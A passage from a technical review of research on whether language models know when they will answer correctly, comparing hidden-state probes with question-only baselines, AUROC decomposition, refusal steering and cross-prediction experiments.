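| Explain, original | 0.495 | 0.629 | 0.847 |
| Explain, new domains | 0.506 | 0.623 | 0.686 |

The probe scored highest on all the original datasets. SCAO scored slightly higher on the changed versions of the three short-answer datasets, and the same was true for the 70B model. Combining SCAO with the hidden state usually scored higher than the hidden state alone, but sometimes scored lower than SCAO alone. For the 70B model on new ParaRel domains, for example, the combination scored 0.708 and SCAO alone scored 0.745.

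It is less clear that SCAO measures self-knowledge. Seo and colleagues do not calculate a remainder for confidence scores, because they assume that such scores contain almost no question-side information. But a single number can encode a question's difficulty, which is enough for a shortcut. The topic predictor in the science and history example also outputs a single number, and it reached 0.81. SCAO does not seem to depend much on the answer format, since removing yes/no and numerical questions from Mintaka left its score at 0.720, but it could still depend on how famous the subject is. Its ranking has only one setting to learn, *n*, so it can overfit very little and would transfer well to new domains whether it reflected stored facts or general difficulty.

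SCAO is weak on long answers. On Explain, it did better than ordinary confidence, which was no better than guessing, but it stayed well below the probe. The task probably explains much of this. Under the grading prompt, a response is false if it contains any factual error, and Llama's confidence in one word about Churchill reveals little about whether the dates and offices it would go on to list are correct. Seo and colleagues suggest that long answers involve more than recalling facts, and limit their conclusions to quick recall.

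### Why AUROCs do not add up

The additive formula behind AQE can't be literally true of AUROCs. If the model part were useless, its AUROC would be 0.5, and the formula would make the combined AUROC 0.5 higher than the question part's. The total would exceed 1 whenever the question part did better than guessing.

Measuring each score from 0.5 helps, but the contributions still do not add. Suppose the question part and the model part are independent, each reaches 0.75 on its own, and the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. If the contributions added, the combined score would be a perfect 1.0, but the best possible combination reaches only 0.83. Subtracting the question part's 0.75 from that leaves 0.08 for the model part, even though the two parts are equally informative.

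What does add up in this case is the square of a transformed score. If *z* is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution applied to an AUROC, then

*z*²_both = *z*²_Q + *z*²_M

For 0.75, *z* is 0.674. Adding two such squares and taking the root yields 0.954, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.83.

Medical statisticians face the same difficulty when they test whether a new risk factor improves a prediction. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Predictive accuracy of risk factors and markers*, simulated thousands of scenarios and found that the same risk factor raised the AUROC less when the original model was already accurate or when the factor was correlated with the existing predictor. They also saw this in the records of 8,635 patients with heart failure, where the new factor was whether a doctor had described the patient as frail. Adding it raised the AUROC from 0.636 to 0.641 for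 a model that predicted death within 30 days from age alone, and from 0.753 to 0.754 for a fuller risk score.

The remainder in AQE should behave in the same way. When the question becomes less informative, an unchanged model-side signal leaves a larger remainder. The formula for *z* can roughly correct for this, if one assumes that the two parts are independent and that sBERT captures all of the question part. It gives the AUROC that the model part would need on its own to account for the gap between the probe and the encoder:

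| Dataset | Remainder, original | Remainder, changed | Model part alone, original | Model part alone, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.062 | 0.128 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | 0.104 | 0.178 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Mintaka (both changes) | 0.104 | 0.112 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Explain | 0.153 | 0.067 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

By this calculation, the model part contributed less after the changes on every dataset, and the same is true for the 70B model. The assumptions are too simplified for the exact values to mean much, but the remainders on ParaRel and HotpotQA could have grown without the probe using any more model-side information.

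A fixed cut-off for the remainder has the same weakness. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat a detector's AUROC above 0.85 as a possible artefact if it is within 0.05 of their text baseline. By that rule, the ParaRel probe would pass for the 8B model, with a remainder of 0.062, but count as a possible artefact for the 70B model, with a remainder of 0.039. After the correction, the two models' values are much closer, at 0.78 and 0.75.

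### Subtracting the baseline or adding to it

Subtraction also assumes that the probe picks up everything the encoder does. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, describe a hypothetical representation for which this fails. It records a word's part of speech only when the word itself doesn't determine it, as with "run", which can be a noun or a verb. Most words aren't ambiguous, so a probe on this representation would do worse than a baseline given only the word. Subtraction would give a negative number, even though the representation contains the information the baseline lacks.

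They propose giving the probe both sources at once. If *B* is the baseline's output and φ(*X*) is the representation under study, their measure is

Perf([*B*; φ(*X*)]) − Perf([*B*; 0])

where the semicolon means that the two lists of numbers are joined end to end, and the zero is a filler. For AQE, this would mean training one probe on sBERT's output together with Llama's hidden state, and another on sBERT's output alone. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* gives the same advice for medicine: compare the established markers with the established and new markers together, not with the new marker alone.

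The two calculations sometimes give almost the same answer. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports both for a probe and a text-feature baseline. With a four-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was 0.035 higher than the baseline's, and adding the probe's score to the baseline raised its AUROC by 0.037. With an eight-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.036 and 0.041. The two calculations could differ far more when the text baseline is strong. On TriviaQA, the text predictor that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested beat their probe by about five points. Subtraction would therefore estimate the model's self-knowledge at about minus five points, even though the probe could still have held information that the text predictor lacked.

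Hewitt and colleagues also recommend measuring performance with log loss, which penalises a predictor more the less probability it gave to the correct label. Unlike differences in AUROC, differences in log loss can be read as amounts of information that a given type of probe can extract. These methods still can't divide up the contents of the hidden state. As *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out, a small gain over question features does not show what share of the hidden state's information concerns difficulty.

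### Information that both sources share

Seo and colleagues present AQE as a special case of Shapley analysis. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among its members. Each member's share is the average amount they add to the earnings when they join, taken over every order in which the members could join one at a time. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) describes the same method with features as the members and a model's goodness of fit as the earnings.

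With only two sources of information there are two orders. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the AUROC is 0.50 with no information, 0.81 with the question part, 0.85 with the model part and 0.90 with both:

| Order | Credit to the question | Credit to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Question first | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Model first | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.18 | 0.22 |

AQE corresponds to the first row alone. The two sources overlap by 0.26, meaning either could supply that much of the score. AQE credits all of this overlap to the question, while the Shapley value splits it evenly. The model part is the better predictor here and has the higher Shapley value, but AQE would leave it with less than a quarter of the total.

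The first row is still a reasonable choice for a test of self-knowledge. If anyone could predict a failure from the question, predicting it with a probe is no evidence of special information in the model's state, even if such information is there. The remainder is therefore a cautious estimate of self-knowledge. But AQE can't establish how much of the probe's score was due to the question.

A full Shapley value would require the score of the model part alone, which nobody knows how to measure, and it might not be an improvement anyway. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, compare the Shapley value with the simpler practice of leaving out one feature and recording the drop in predictive accuracy. They show that a Shapley value is a weighted average of such drops, and that information shared between features distorts both measures. If several features always have the same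 value, leaving out any one of them doesn't reduce accuracy, so all of them look unimportant. Conversely, the Shapley value can give a large share to a feature that doesn't affect the outcome, because it is correlated with features that do. Verdinelli and Wasserman also question why importance should add up to a total, and recommend a modified version of the leave-one-out measure.

### What a weak encoder can miss

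A low AQE doesn't prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts. The same is true of a low score from a baseline in natural language inference that sees only one of the two sentences. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) added a code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. For example, code word A in the premise meant that the premise implied the hypothesis if the hypothesis contained B, contradicted it if it contained F, and left it open if it contained D. Every code word appeared with all three labels, so a system that saw only one sentence could do no better than guess. But a system that saw both could get every answer right from the code words alone, without understanding either sentence.

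They found a milder version of this in SNLI itself. A classifier that read only the hypothesis was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, solving 15% of the examples it had previously failed. Although the noun seems useless to a person, it helped the classifier correctly choose contradiction when the premise ended in "camera" and the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying", because similar training examples paired smiling for a camera with crying.

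Another of their examples is closer to the problem with AQE. SWAG is a multiple-choice dataset whose wrong answers were selected so that a set of weak classifiers would fail. BERT, a stronger language model, then solved it easily. Unlike a hypothesis-only system, sBERT reads the whole question, but it can still miss a pattern that a stronger model would detect.

This is hard to fix, because the two assumptions about sBERT conflict. It must contain very little factual knowledge, so that its output can't reveal which facts Llama has stored, but judging how hard a question is often takes such knowledge. For example, one HotpotQA question asks about the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*. A film buff would know that this was Shirley Temple and that her later career is well documented, and could guess that many language models would answer correctly. This guess requires no access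 to Llama, so the information behind it belongs on the question side, but an encoder that lacks the actress's identity can't use it. The low AQE of 0.554 on HotpotQA without comparison questions may partly reflect this, since the remaining questions all require an intermediate step like identifying the actress.

Any question-side information that sBERT misses stays in the remainder, where it looks like self-knowledge. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, studied the general problem in the social sciences, where researchers often try to show that one measure adds information beyond another. If the measure they control for is imperfect, part of the confound remains, and the new measure can appear to add information when it doesn't. In their simulations, such false findings were most common with large samples and moderately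 reliable measures, and in some cases their rate approached 100%. Collecting more questions would therefore not solve the problem for AQE. A larger language model would estimate difficulty better than sBERT, but it would also have more knowledge of its own.

The tests on new domains measure how well a predictor transfers as well as how much it relies on shortcuts. Llama may still be right more often in some of the new ParaRel domains than in others, and a predictor trained on them could then still use the topic. The AQE of 0.576 shows only that what the second probe learned from the old domains was of little use in the new ones. Llama's hidden states might also encode something like fame in a form that transfers better than sBERT's, and the remainder would then include this too. Training the second probe on some questions from the new domains would show how much question-side information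 they contain, but Seo and colleagues do not report such a test. On Mintaka and Explain, setting aside half the domains for testing also left the probes with less training data.

A high AQE also doesn't prove that the probe used the shortcuts. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) summarizes the earlier work as showing that a successful partial-input baseline is evidence that a cue exists, but not that models use it. On ParaRel, the encoder matched 84% of the probe's advantage, but the probe could have made some of the same predictions from model-side information. The probe's weaker performance on new domains is better evidence that it relied on shortcuts, though not conclusive, because it reflects what the probe had learned.

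Before Seo and colleagues, *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) used BERT as a text-only baseline for predicting whether a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed, on the grounds that BERT could only draw on the text. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) reported a result less favourable to probes than any in the AQE experiments. Classifiers trained on sBERT and OpenAI embeddings did about as well as a probe on the hidden states of Llama 2 7B and Mistral, so the remainder there would be close to zero.

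The same paper found that predictions improved a great deal when the researchers trained the language model itself to estimate its uncertainty, instead of only reading its hidden states. These estimates also worked about as well on social science questions as on other subjects, even though the training data contained almost no social science questions. Memorised success rates for each topic can't easily explain that result. But a trained seven-billion-parameter model also processes questions far better than sBERT does, so its lead could come from that, from knowledge of its own abilities, or from both.

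## Comparing probes with stronger question-only baselines

AQE relies on one small encoder, which can miss question-side information that a better predictor would use. A stricter control is to build several predictors from the prompt, each with different clues, and to credit the hidden state only with what it adds to the best of them. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, scores every probe by this margin:

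margin = accuracy of the best probe − accuracy of the best prompt-only predictor

### Old facts that a model does not know

Kazei built a benchmark for this purpose, ConfabQA, with 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 488 concern events after the training cutoff (the date a model's training data ends), 143 concern well-known older facts, and 153 concern obscure older facts.

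ConfabQA includes obscure questions to block a common shortcut. If a benchmark combines easy questions about the past with questions about recent events, a model will get most of the first group right and most of the second group wrong. A probe for correctness can then succeed by detecting that a question mentions 2025. On ConfabQA, a few simple features of the text identified the recent questions with 95% accuracy. The obscure questions are about the past, but a small model is still likely to get them wrong. For example, when asked which man won the Best Actor Oscar in 1968 for *In the Heat of the Night*, Qwen3-1.7B, the small Alibaba model that Kazei studied most closely, confidently names someone other than Rod Steiger. It got 62.2% of the well-known questions right, 33.3% of the obscure ones and 19.5% of the recent ones.

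Other models did not fit the design as well. Llama 3.2 3B got 75% of the obscure questions right and only one of the 488 recent ones. Predicting a right answer to every older question and a wrong answer to every recent one would have been 92.6% accurate for Llama, compared with 94.3% for Kazei's best probe. It is therefore safer to train and score a probe on the older questions alone, which Kazei also did. In science, Qwen even did better on recent questions (42.0%) than on older ones (28.7%), because it had apparently picked up some recent facts about OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX.

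### What the hidden state adds on ConfabQA

Kazei trained four prompt-only predictors for each test:

- One uses word counts, with more weight for rare words (a method known as TF-IDF).
- One uses surface features, such as the question's length, the year it mentions, and how many capitalised words, digits and commas it has.
- One uses the surface features and the domain, such as history or cinema.
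- One uses the surface features, the domain and the category (well-known, obscure or recent). This is a demanding rival, because the category contains a person's judgement of how hard the question is.

The probes use the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, compressed from 2,048 numbers to 16. Kazei trained one at each of 29 positions in the network, which the paper counts as layers, and reported the best. These are the results for Qwen:

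| What the predictor has to tell | Number of questions | Always guessing the commoner label | Best prompt-only predictor | Best probe | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or not, all questions | 784 | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Right or not, older questions | 296 | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| Right or not, obscure questions | 153 | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |
| Refusal or confident error, all questions | 549 | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
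| Refusal or confident error, recent questions | 393 | 62.6% | 77.4% | 87.0% | +9.6 |

On the older questions, the probe beats the simple guess by 32.1 points, and the best prompt-only predictor beats the simple guess by 29.1. The probe's lead over that predictor is therefore 3.0 points, or about nine questions. On the obscure questions, the probe gets about four fewer right than a predictor that uses only surface features.

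Kazei generated the questions from templates such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in {year}?", so surface features such as length and capital letters can reveal which template a question came from. The template helps predict whether Qwen will answer correctly, because Qwen does much better on some templates than on others. Questions from the same template could appear in both the training and the test data, which helps the prompt-only predictors at least as much as the probes. The hidden state might therefore add more on a benchmark with more varied questions.

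Choosing the best of 29 layers favours the probe. Each layer's accuracy is partly luck, so the highest tends to be too high, even if no layer contains useful information. Kazei measured this bias by shuffling the labels, which destroys any real signal, and calculating the margin again. The average margin was 0.6 points, and 5% of the shuffles gave more than 1.3. A margin of about one point is therefore no evidence that a probe has found useful information.

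The margins for correctness are larger than that, but unstable. Kazei repeated the test on 30 random subsets with equal numbers of each label. The average margin was 4.3 points for all questions, 1.3 for the older ones and 1.0 for the obscure ones. Some subsets in both smaller groups gave a negative margin.

### Predicting a refusal

When Qwen lacks an answer, it either declines or gives a confident wrong one, which Kazei calls a confabulation. The hidden state is much more useful for distinguishing refusals from confabulations, adding 7.4 points for Qwen and 16.3 for Google's Gemma 2 2B. It added only 2.2 for Llama, but Llama refused 475 of the 487 recent questions it failed, so there was little variation to predict.

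Kazei explains the contrast with correctness by arguing that refusing is the model's own decision. The late hidden state is part of the computation that produces this decision, so it must contain some trace of it. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and a model does not have to represent correctness at all.

This explanation is convincing, but it makes the refusal result less relevant to self-knowledge, because the probe had mostly learned to predict how the response would begin. Nearly all of Qwen's refusals begin with words like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", and the last layer comes just before the choice of the first word. When Kazei converted the probe's direction into the words it makes most likely, the top ten were all forms of "as" in English or Chinese.

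Steering experiments support this. Kazei took 30 recent questions that Qwen had answered wrongly and pushed the hidden state towards refusal just before the first word. With a push about as large as the hidden state itself, 97% of the responses opened like refusals, but only 30% were refusals. For example, Qwen had answered that Luis Llosa directed *Emilia Pérez*, whose director is Jacques Audiard. After the push, it began "As of 2024" and gave another wrong name, Miguel Ángel Martínez. Forcing Qwen to begin with "As", without changing the hidden state, produced refusals 37% of the time. In Gemma, pushes of up to about the size of its hidden state turned 30% to 40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for pushes in random directions.

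Pushing Qwen away from refusal also revealed no hidden knowledge. On questions Qwen had refused, a strong push cut refusals to 17%, but 77% of the responses were wrong answers. Where Qwen had originally been right, it stayed right 93% of the time under the same push. The refusal direction seems to control how Qwen opens its response, and what comes next depends largely on whether Qwen has stored the fact. Pushing along the direction that predicted correctness had no consistent effect. A strong push either way made 17% of wrong answers right.

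The size of the contrast between refusal and correctness depends on which model grades the answers. Qwen graded its own answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded them with web search and gave a different grade to 13%. With Gemini's labels, the refusal probe's margin over word counts fell from 7.7 points to 3.9, while the correctness probe's rose from 6.0 to 9.8. Word counts were not the strongest baseline for correctness, so these figures can't replace the margins in the table, but they make the contrast less certain. The answer key also has errors. An automated check of 400 recent questions flagged 22 for wrong answers or false premises and another 43 as ambiguous.

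### Llama's larger margin

Llama's correctness probe did far better on two other datasets, TriviaQA and PopQA (a set of questions generated from the Wikidata database). It beat the best prompt-only predictor by 21.3 points on TriviaQA and 24.9 on PopQA, compared with 9.6 and 4.4 for Qwen's probe.

Kazei suggests that Llama's larger margin comes from its training. According to Meta's report on Llama 3, its developers looked for questions that the model answered confidently but wrongly, and trained it to refuse them. The reports on Qwen3 and Gemma 2 mention nothing similar. Learning when to refuse could have led Llama to represent more clearly what it knows. Size is an unlikely explanation, since Qwen3-4B is larger than Llama 3.2 3B but had a margin of only 5.8 points on PopQA. However, the two families differ in many other ways, and no one has tested the effect of changing only the refusal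 training.

Refusals explain a small part of the probe's margin. Llama refused to answer 62.9% of the PopQA questions, and refusals count as incorrect, so the probe could gain accuracy by predicting them. With refusals excluded, the margin was still 20.8 points on PopQA and 17.7 on TriviaQA.

A larger concern is that the prompt-only predictors are weak on these datasets. PopQA covers subjects that range from famous to almost unknown, and a word counter trained on a couple of hundred questions can't learn which names are famous. A language model has learned much of this, so a probe can read it from the hidden state. But fame is question-side information, and some of Llama's 25-point margin probably comes from it. Qwen's small margin on the same dataset suggests that fame isn't the whole explanation, although Qwen may also represent fame less clearly. Comparing the two models changes both the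 hidden states and the labels, so it can't show how much of Llama's margin comes from fame.

Kazei also trained a probe on each of the three datasets and tested it on the other two. Llama's probes kept 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common label, while Qwen's and Gemma's did worse on average than that guess. Because this advantage isn't measured against the prompt-only predictors, it could include fame or any other question-side information that transfers. Predicting refusals may also have helped the probes. Two of the transfers to ConfabQA reached about 94% accuracy, and at least 475 of Llama's 544 failures on that dataset were refusals.

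### Removing the effect of length

Instead of comparing a probe with a rival, researchers can remove a suspected shortcut from the hidden state, a method called residualisation. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* does this for prompt length. It tests Qwen3-4B on 444 programming tasks from a benchmark called LiveCodeBench, of which the model solved 40% at the first attempt. Its hidden state has 2,560 numbers. For each number *h*_j, the method fits a straight line to the length *L* of the prompt:

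*h*_j = *a*_j + *b*_j*L* + *r*_j

It then subtracts the part that length predicts, *a*_j + *b*_j*L*, and gives the probe only the remainder *r*_j. It fits the lines only on the training tasks. It also chooses the layer using only those tasks, which avoids the bias that affects Kazei's margins. Residualisation lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.881 to 0.842, still far above the 0.657 for length alone.

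Residualisation removes only the linear effect of length. A curved relationship could remain, but it probably matters little here, since more flexible models given only the length did no better than 0.657. Cues unrelated to length are a bigger problem. LiveCodeBench labels its tasks easy, medium or hard. Suppose, for illustration, that a model solves 80% of the easy tasks, 35% of the medium ones and 10% of the hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A predictor given only these labels would have an AUROC of 0.82. If the average task length were the same at each difficulty level, residualisation would remove none of this information.

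Another experiment on LiveCodeBench suggests that prompt length misses much of the information in a prompt that predicts success. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) predicted whether Qwen2.5-Coder-3B would solve a task in at least one of five attempts. Length reached an AUROC of 0.64, counts of individual words 0.86 and a probe 0.91. The earlier experiment used a different model and definition of success, but a word-count baseline might have come close to the probe there too.

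Residualisation can also remove too much. If a model represents that it can't do a task, and most such tasks are long, then subtracting the effect of length removes some of this model-side information. The drop from 0.881 to 0.842 therefore doesn't measure how much the original probe depended on length.

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* set a stricter test by requiring in advance that probes beat a text-based predictor by 0.05 AUROC. The probes predicted whether long mathematical reasoning had led to the right answer. They led by only about 0.035 and failed the test on both models. The text predictor used the written reasoning as well as the problem, so it was more than a question-only baseline. It also beat a logistic regression on the same features, so Kazei's prompt-only predictors, which are all logistic regressions, may understate how much can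 be predicted from the prompt. When *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* included six question features in the baseline, hidden states added about 0.05 AUROC.

### Hard for people and hard for a model

Lugoloobi and colleagues used a careful measure of how hard each question is, which all of these baselines lack. It comes with a set of about 4,000 problems from American secondary-school mathematics competitions. Each problem has a difficulty score calculated from students' results using item response theory, which rates problems in roughly the way the Elo system rates chess players.

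They trained one set of probes to predict this human difficulty and another to predict how often the target model would solve the problem. The target models were two Qwen2.5-Math models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which has low, medium and high settings for how long it reasons. The scores are Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings. A score of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.

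| Target model | Human difficulty, probe | Human difficulty, word counts | Model's success rate, probe | Model's success rate, word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

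Human difficulty is question-side information, since a problem's human difficulty score is the same whichever model attempts it. Every model's hidden states predicted human difficulty well, and better than they predicted the model's own success. A probe for correctness can therefore use a strong measure of general difficulty that word counts only partly capture.

Lugoloobi and colleagues argue that the probes for success found a model-specific notion of difficulty in the hidden states, distinct from human difficulty. As GPT-OSS reasoned for longer, it solved more of the problems that people find hard, and the correlation between the probe's predictions and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 at the low reasoning setting to about 0.45 at the high one. At every setting, the probe predicted the model's success better than human difficulty did.

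The results show that the probe was not just measuring how hard problems are for people. But some problems can be hard for language models in general without being hard for people, for example if they depend on a diagram that the text leaves out. A probe that detected this kind of difficulty would outperform the human scores without revealing anything specific to its own model.

The probe may have done worse at higher settings simply because the success rates became harder to predict, rather than because its signal faded. The word-count baseline fell by about as much, from 0.42 to 0.25, which supports this explanation. The researchers estimated each rate for GPT-OSS from only five attempts. At the high setting, the majority answer was right on 84% of the problems, so many success rates must have been close to 100%, and the differences between them would have been mostly due to chance.

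### Moving to new subjects

If a question-side shortcut is specific to one dataset, a probe that relies on it should fail elsewhere. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested this by taking their probes and their text predictor, both trained on TriviaQA, to other datasets. They chose the probe's layer on 10,000 trivia questions that they set aside for this purpose. The differences in AUROC across all six models were as follows:

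| Test questions | Probe minus text predictor, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −0.055 to +0.067 |
| Birth years of notable people | +0.057 to +0.125 |
| Countries that cities are in | +0.069 to +0.216 |
| Olympic gold medals | −0.036 to +0.202 |
| Simple arithmetic | +0.289 to +0.510 |
| GSM8K word problems | −0.074 to +0.020 |

On TriviaQA, the text predictor outperformed the probe for every model except the largest, Llama 3.3 70B. On questions about people, cities and arithmetic, the probe did better for all six models. The researchers attribute the text predictor's losses to accidental features of the trivia questions, and they base their argument for a signal of competence on the probe's better transfer.

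The arithmetic result weakens that case. The probe's largest advantage is on questions like "What is 5 plus 2?", whose difficulty is the easiest to judge by reading them, because calculations with larger numbers are harder. A text predictor trained on trivia had no reason to learn this. A language model's hidden state could represent "easy" and "hard" in a similar way for trivia and arithmetic, and a probe would then transfer well by using difficulty alone.

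The probes also didn't find one signal that works everywhere. When the researchers trained separate probes on the smaller datasets, most of the directions were nearly at right angles to each other, and the researchers acknowledge that some may reflect cues specific to a dataset. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern for directions that separate right from wrong answers. A direction learned from school science questions transferred to related subjects but not to TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. They scored questions together with answers and compared the result only with the answer's probability, so their work doesn't show how much the question contributes.

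The trivia probes scored between 0.50 and 0.60 on GSM8K, which is also a failure of transfer rather than a lack of information. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on GSM8K itself and reached 0.767 with Qwen2.5-Math 7B, and a probe trained on harder mathematics problems still reached 0.720.

### When several models agree about difficulty

A probe can beat text-based predictors and still measure a property of the question. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, trained probes on four models, using 497 competition problems, to predict how long one reference model would reason about a problem. They took this length as a measure of difficulty, then used the probes to predict whether a model that had solved a problem would still respond correctly after someone reworded it or added a contradictory premise.

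The probes made 28 correct predictions out of 34, compared with 24 for a predictor based on the problem's length, so by Kazei's standard the hidden states added something. But the four models' probes ranked the problems almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.926. Their correlations with the reasoning lengths they were trained to predict were lower, at 0.77 to 0.79. Sharing a training target would make the probes more similar, but agreement this close suggests that they all found the same property of the problems. Surface features explained about half of the variation in what the probes measured.

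Problem difficulty did not reliably predict failure either. On the competition problems, predicting that easier problems would be more robust gave an AUROC of 0.883. On another set of mathematics problems, the same rule gave 0.346, meaning that harder problems tended to be more robust. The researchers attribute most of this reversal to a type of rewriting that was applied more often to easy problems in the second dataset.

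## Asking another model to make the same prediction

A word counter or a small encoder can miss how famous a person is or how hard a problem is, but another large language model can estimate both about as well as the target model can. Researchers can therefore train the other model on the target model's correctness labels and check whether it predicts them as well as the target model does. They call this cross-prediction, as opposed to self-prediction, where a model predicts its own correctness.

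### The argument and its premises

The argument has four premises:

1. If a model has privileged knowledge of its own correctness, its states contain information about which questions it will get right that nobody could get from the questions.
2. Training on the correctness labels teaches the model to use this information.
3. A second model that trains on the same questions and labels can learn everything else that predicts the labels, including the target model's weak topics. But it has no access to the target model's states or to a good substitute for them.
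4. The second model is as good as the target model at judging questions and learning from examples.

The target model should therefore make the better predictions. In the science and history example, both models could learn from the labels that the target is weak in history, but only the target could also check whether it has stored the date of a particular treaty. Psychologists similarly ask whether people judge their own memory better than an observer can.

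*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) uses this comparison to define introspection. Under this definition, a model knows a fact about itself through introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model with the same training data does not. A model's report that it is bad at three-digit multiplication would fail this test if its training data had included many corrections of its answers, because another model could infer the same thing from them.

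If the two models predict equally well, at least one premise is false, but we can't tell which from the tie alone. The target model may have no privileged knowledge, or it may have some that the training failed to bring out. The second model may be better at judging questions, which would make up for having no access to the target's memory. Or the two models may lack so many of the same facts that the second can use its own gaps to predict the target's.

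A lead for the target model isn't conclusive either, because it may simply be better at predicting any model's answers. Researchers can check for this by running the test in both directions. If S(A→B) is the score of model A when it predicts model B's correctness, then

self-advantage = ½[S(A→A) + S(B→B)] − ½[S(A→B) + S(B→A)]

Each model is the predictor once and the target once in each half of the formula. A model that is generally better at predicting, or generally easier to predict, therefore raises both halves by about the same amount, and this effect cancels out.

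### Two models trained on each other's records

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* contains an early version of the test. The researchers acknowledged that P(IK), their trained estimate of whether a model knows an answer, might only reflect how hard a question is in general. To check, they took two models with 12 billion parameters and the same architecture but different training data. One was trained on four passes through a high-quality dataset, and the other on a single pass plus a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They then trained each model to predict P(IK) from its own results on TriviaQA.

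The models got many of the same test questions right, but model A alone answered 650 correctly and model B alone answered 826. These are their average scores on those questions:

| Questions | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|
| The 650 that A alone answered correctly | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| The 826 that B alone answered correctly | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher scores to the questions it alone got right, by 0.055 for A and 0.068 for B. General difficulty can't explain this, because it would have pushed both models' scores in the same direction. But each model had trained on its own labels, so it could have learned its strong and weak topics from them, as the topic predictor did in the science and history example.

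A second experiment removed this difference. The researchers trained each model on A's record and, separately, on B's, which produced four predictors. They reported the AUROC and the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

| Predictor | AUROC, A's record | AUROC, B's record | Brier score, A's record | Brier score, B's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
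| Model A | 0.8633 | 0.8460 | 0.1491 | 0.1582 |
| Model B | 0.8631 | 0.8717 | 0.1497 | 0.1443 |

The two models predicted A's record equally well, but B was better than A at predicting B's record, by 2.6 points of AUROC. Results were similar when only the questions where the two models differed were included. The researchers call these results mixed but encouraging.

The formula above gives a self-advantage of 0.013. This could mean that both models have a small self-advantage and that B is also a slightly better predictor overall, which would hide A's advantage on A's record. Or it could mean that B has some privileged knowledge and A has none. With only one score for each pairing, chance differences between training runs might also explain much of the result. The pair was also a hard case for the test, since two models with the same architecture and overlapping training data probably lack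 many of the same facts.

### Hiding the answer from the predictor

*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* reached the more sceptical conclusion that learned uncertainty is probably not specific to a model. The researchers concluded this because, after training, Mistral 7B predicted the correctness of Llama 2 7B's answers better than Llama 2 did, and because text embeddings had matched their probes.

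However, their predictors saw the proposed answer as well as the question, so Mistral could have checked Llama 2's answers against its own knowledge. Another of their experiments suggests that checking answers helps prediction a good deal. They replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original correctness labels, so that a predictor could learn only which questions the answering model tended to get wrong. This predictor did about as well as a probe on frozen hidden states, but significantly worse than one trained on the real answers.

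Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, therefore ran the comparison with and without the answer. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The target model wrote a full response to each question, and another model graded it against the answer key. The researchers trained predictors on about 10,000 of the graded questions and tested them on about 3,500 others.

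In one version, the predictor reads the question and the response, then says "yes" or "no" to whether the response is correct. In the other, it reads only the question and the target model's name, then says whether that model will answer correctly. The probability it gives to "yes" is its score. The main comparison is between Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which have the same number of layers and equally long hidden states, so fine-tuning should affect them similarly. These are the AUROCs:

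| Target model | Predictor | Answer shown | Answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 70B | 0.788 | 0.747 |
| Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | 0.875 | 0.753 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Qwen2.5 72B | 0.838 | 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3 70B | 0.784 | 0.732 |

When shown Llama's answers, Qwen was much better than Llama at predicting whether they were correct. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it scored 83.5% on MMLU and Llama scored 78.3%. For example, if Llama chose C and Qwen can identify B as the right answer, Qwen can mark Llama's response wrong without any other information about Llama, while Llama is likely to mark it right.

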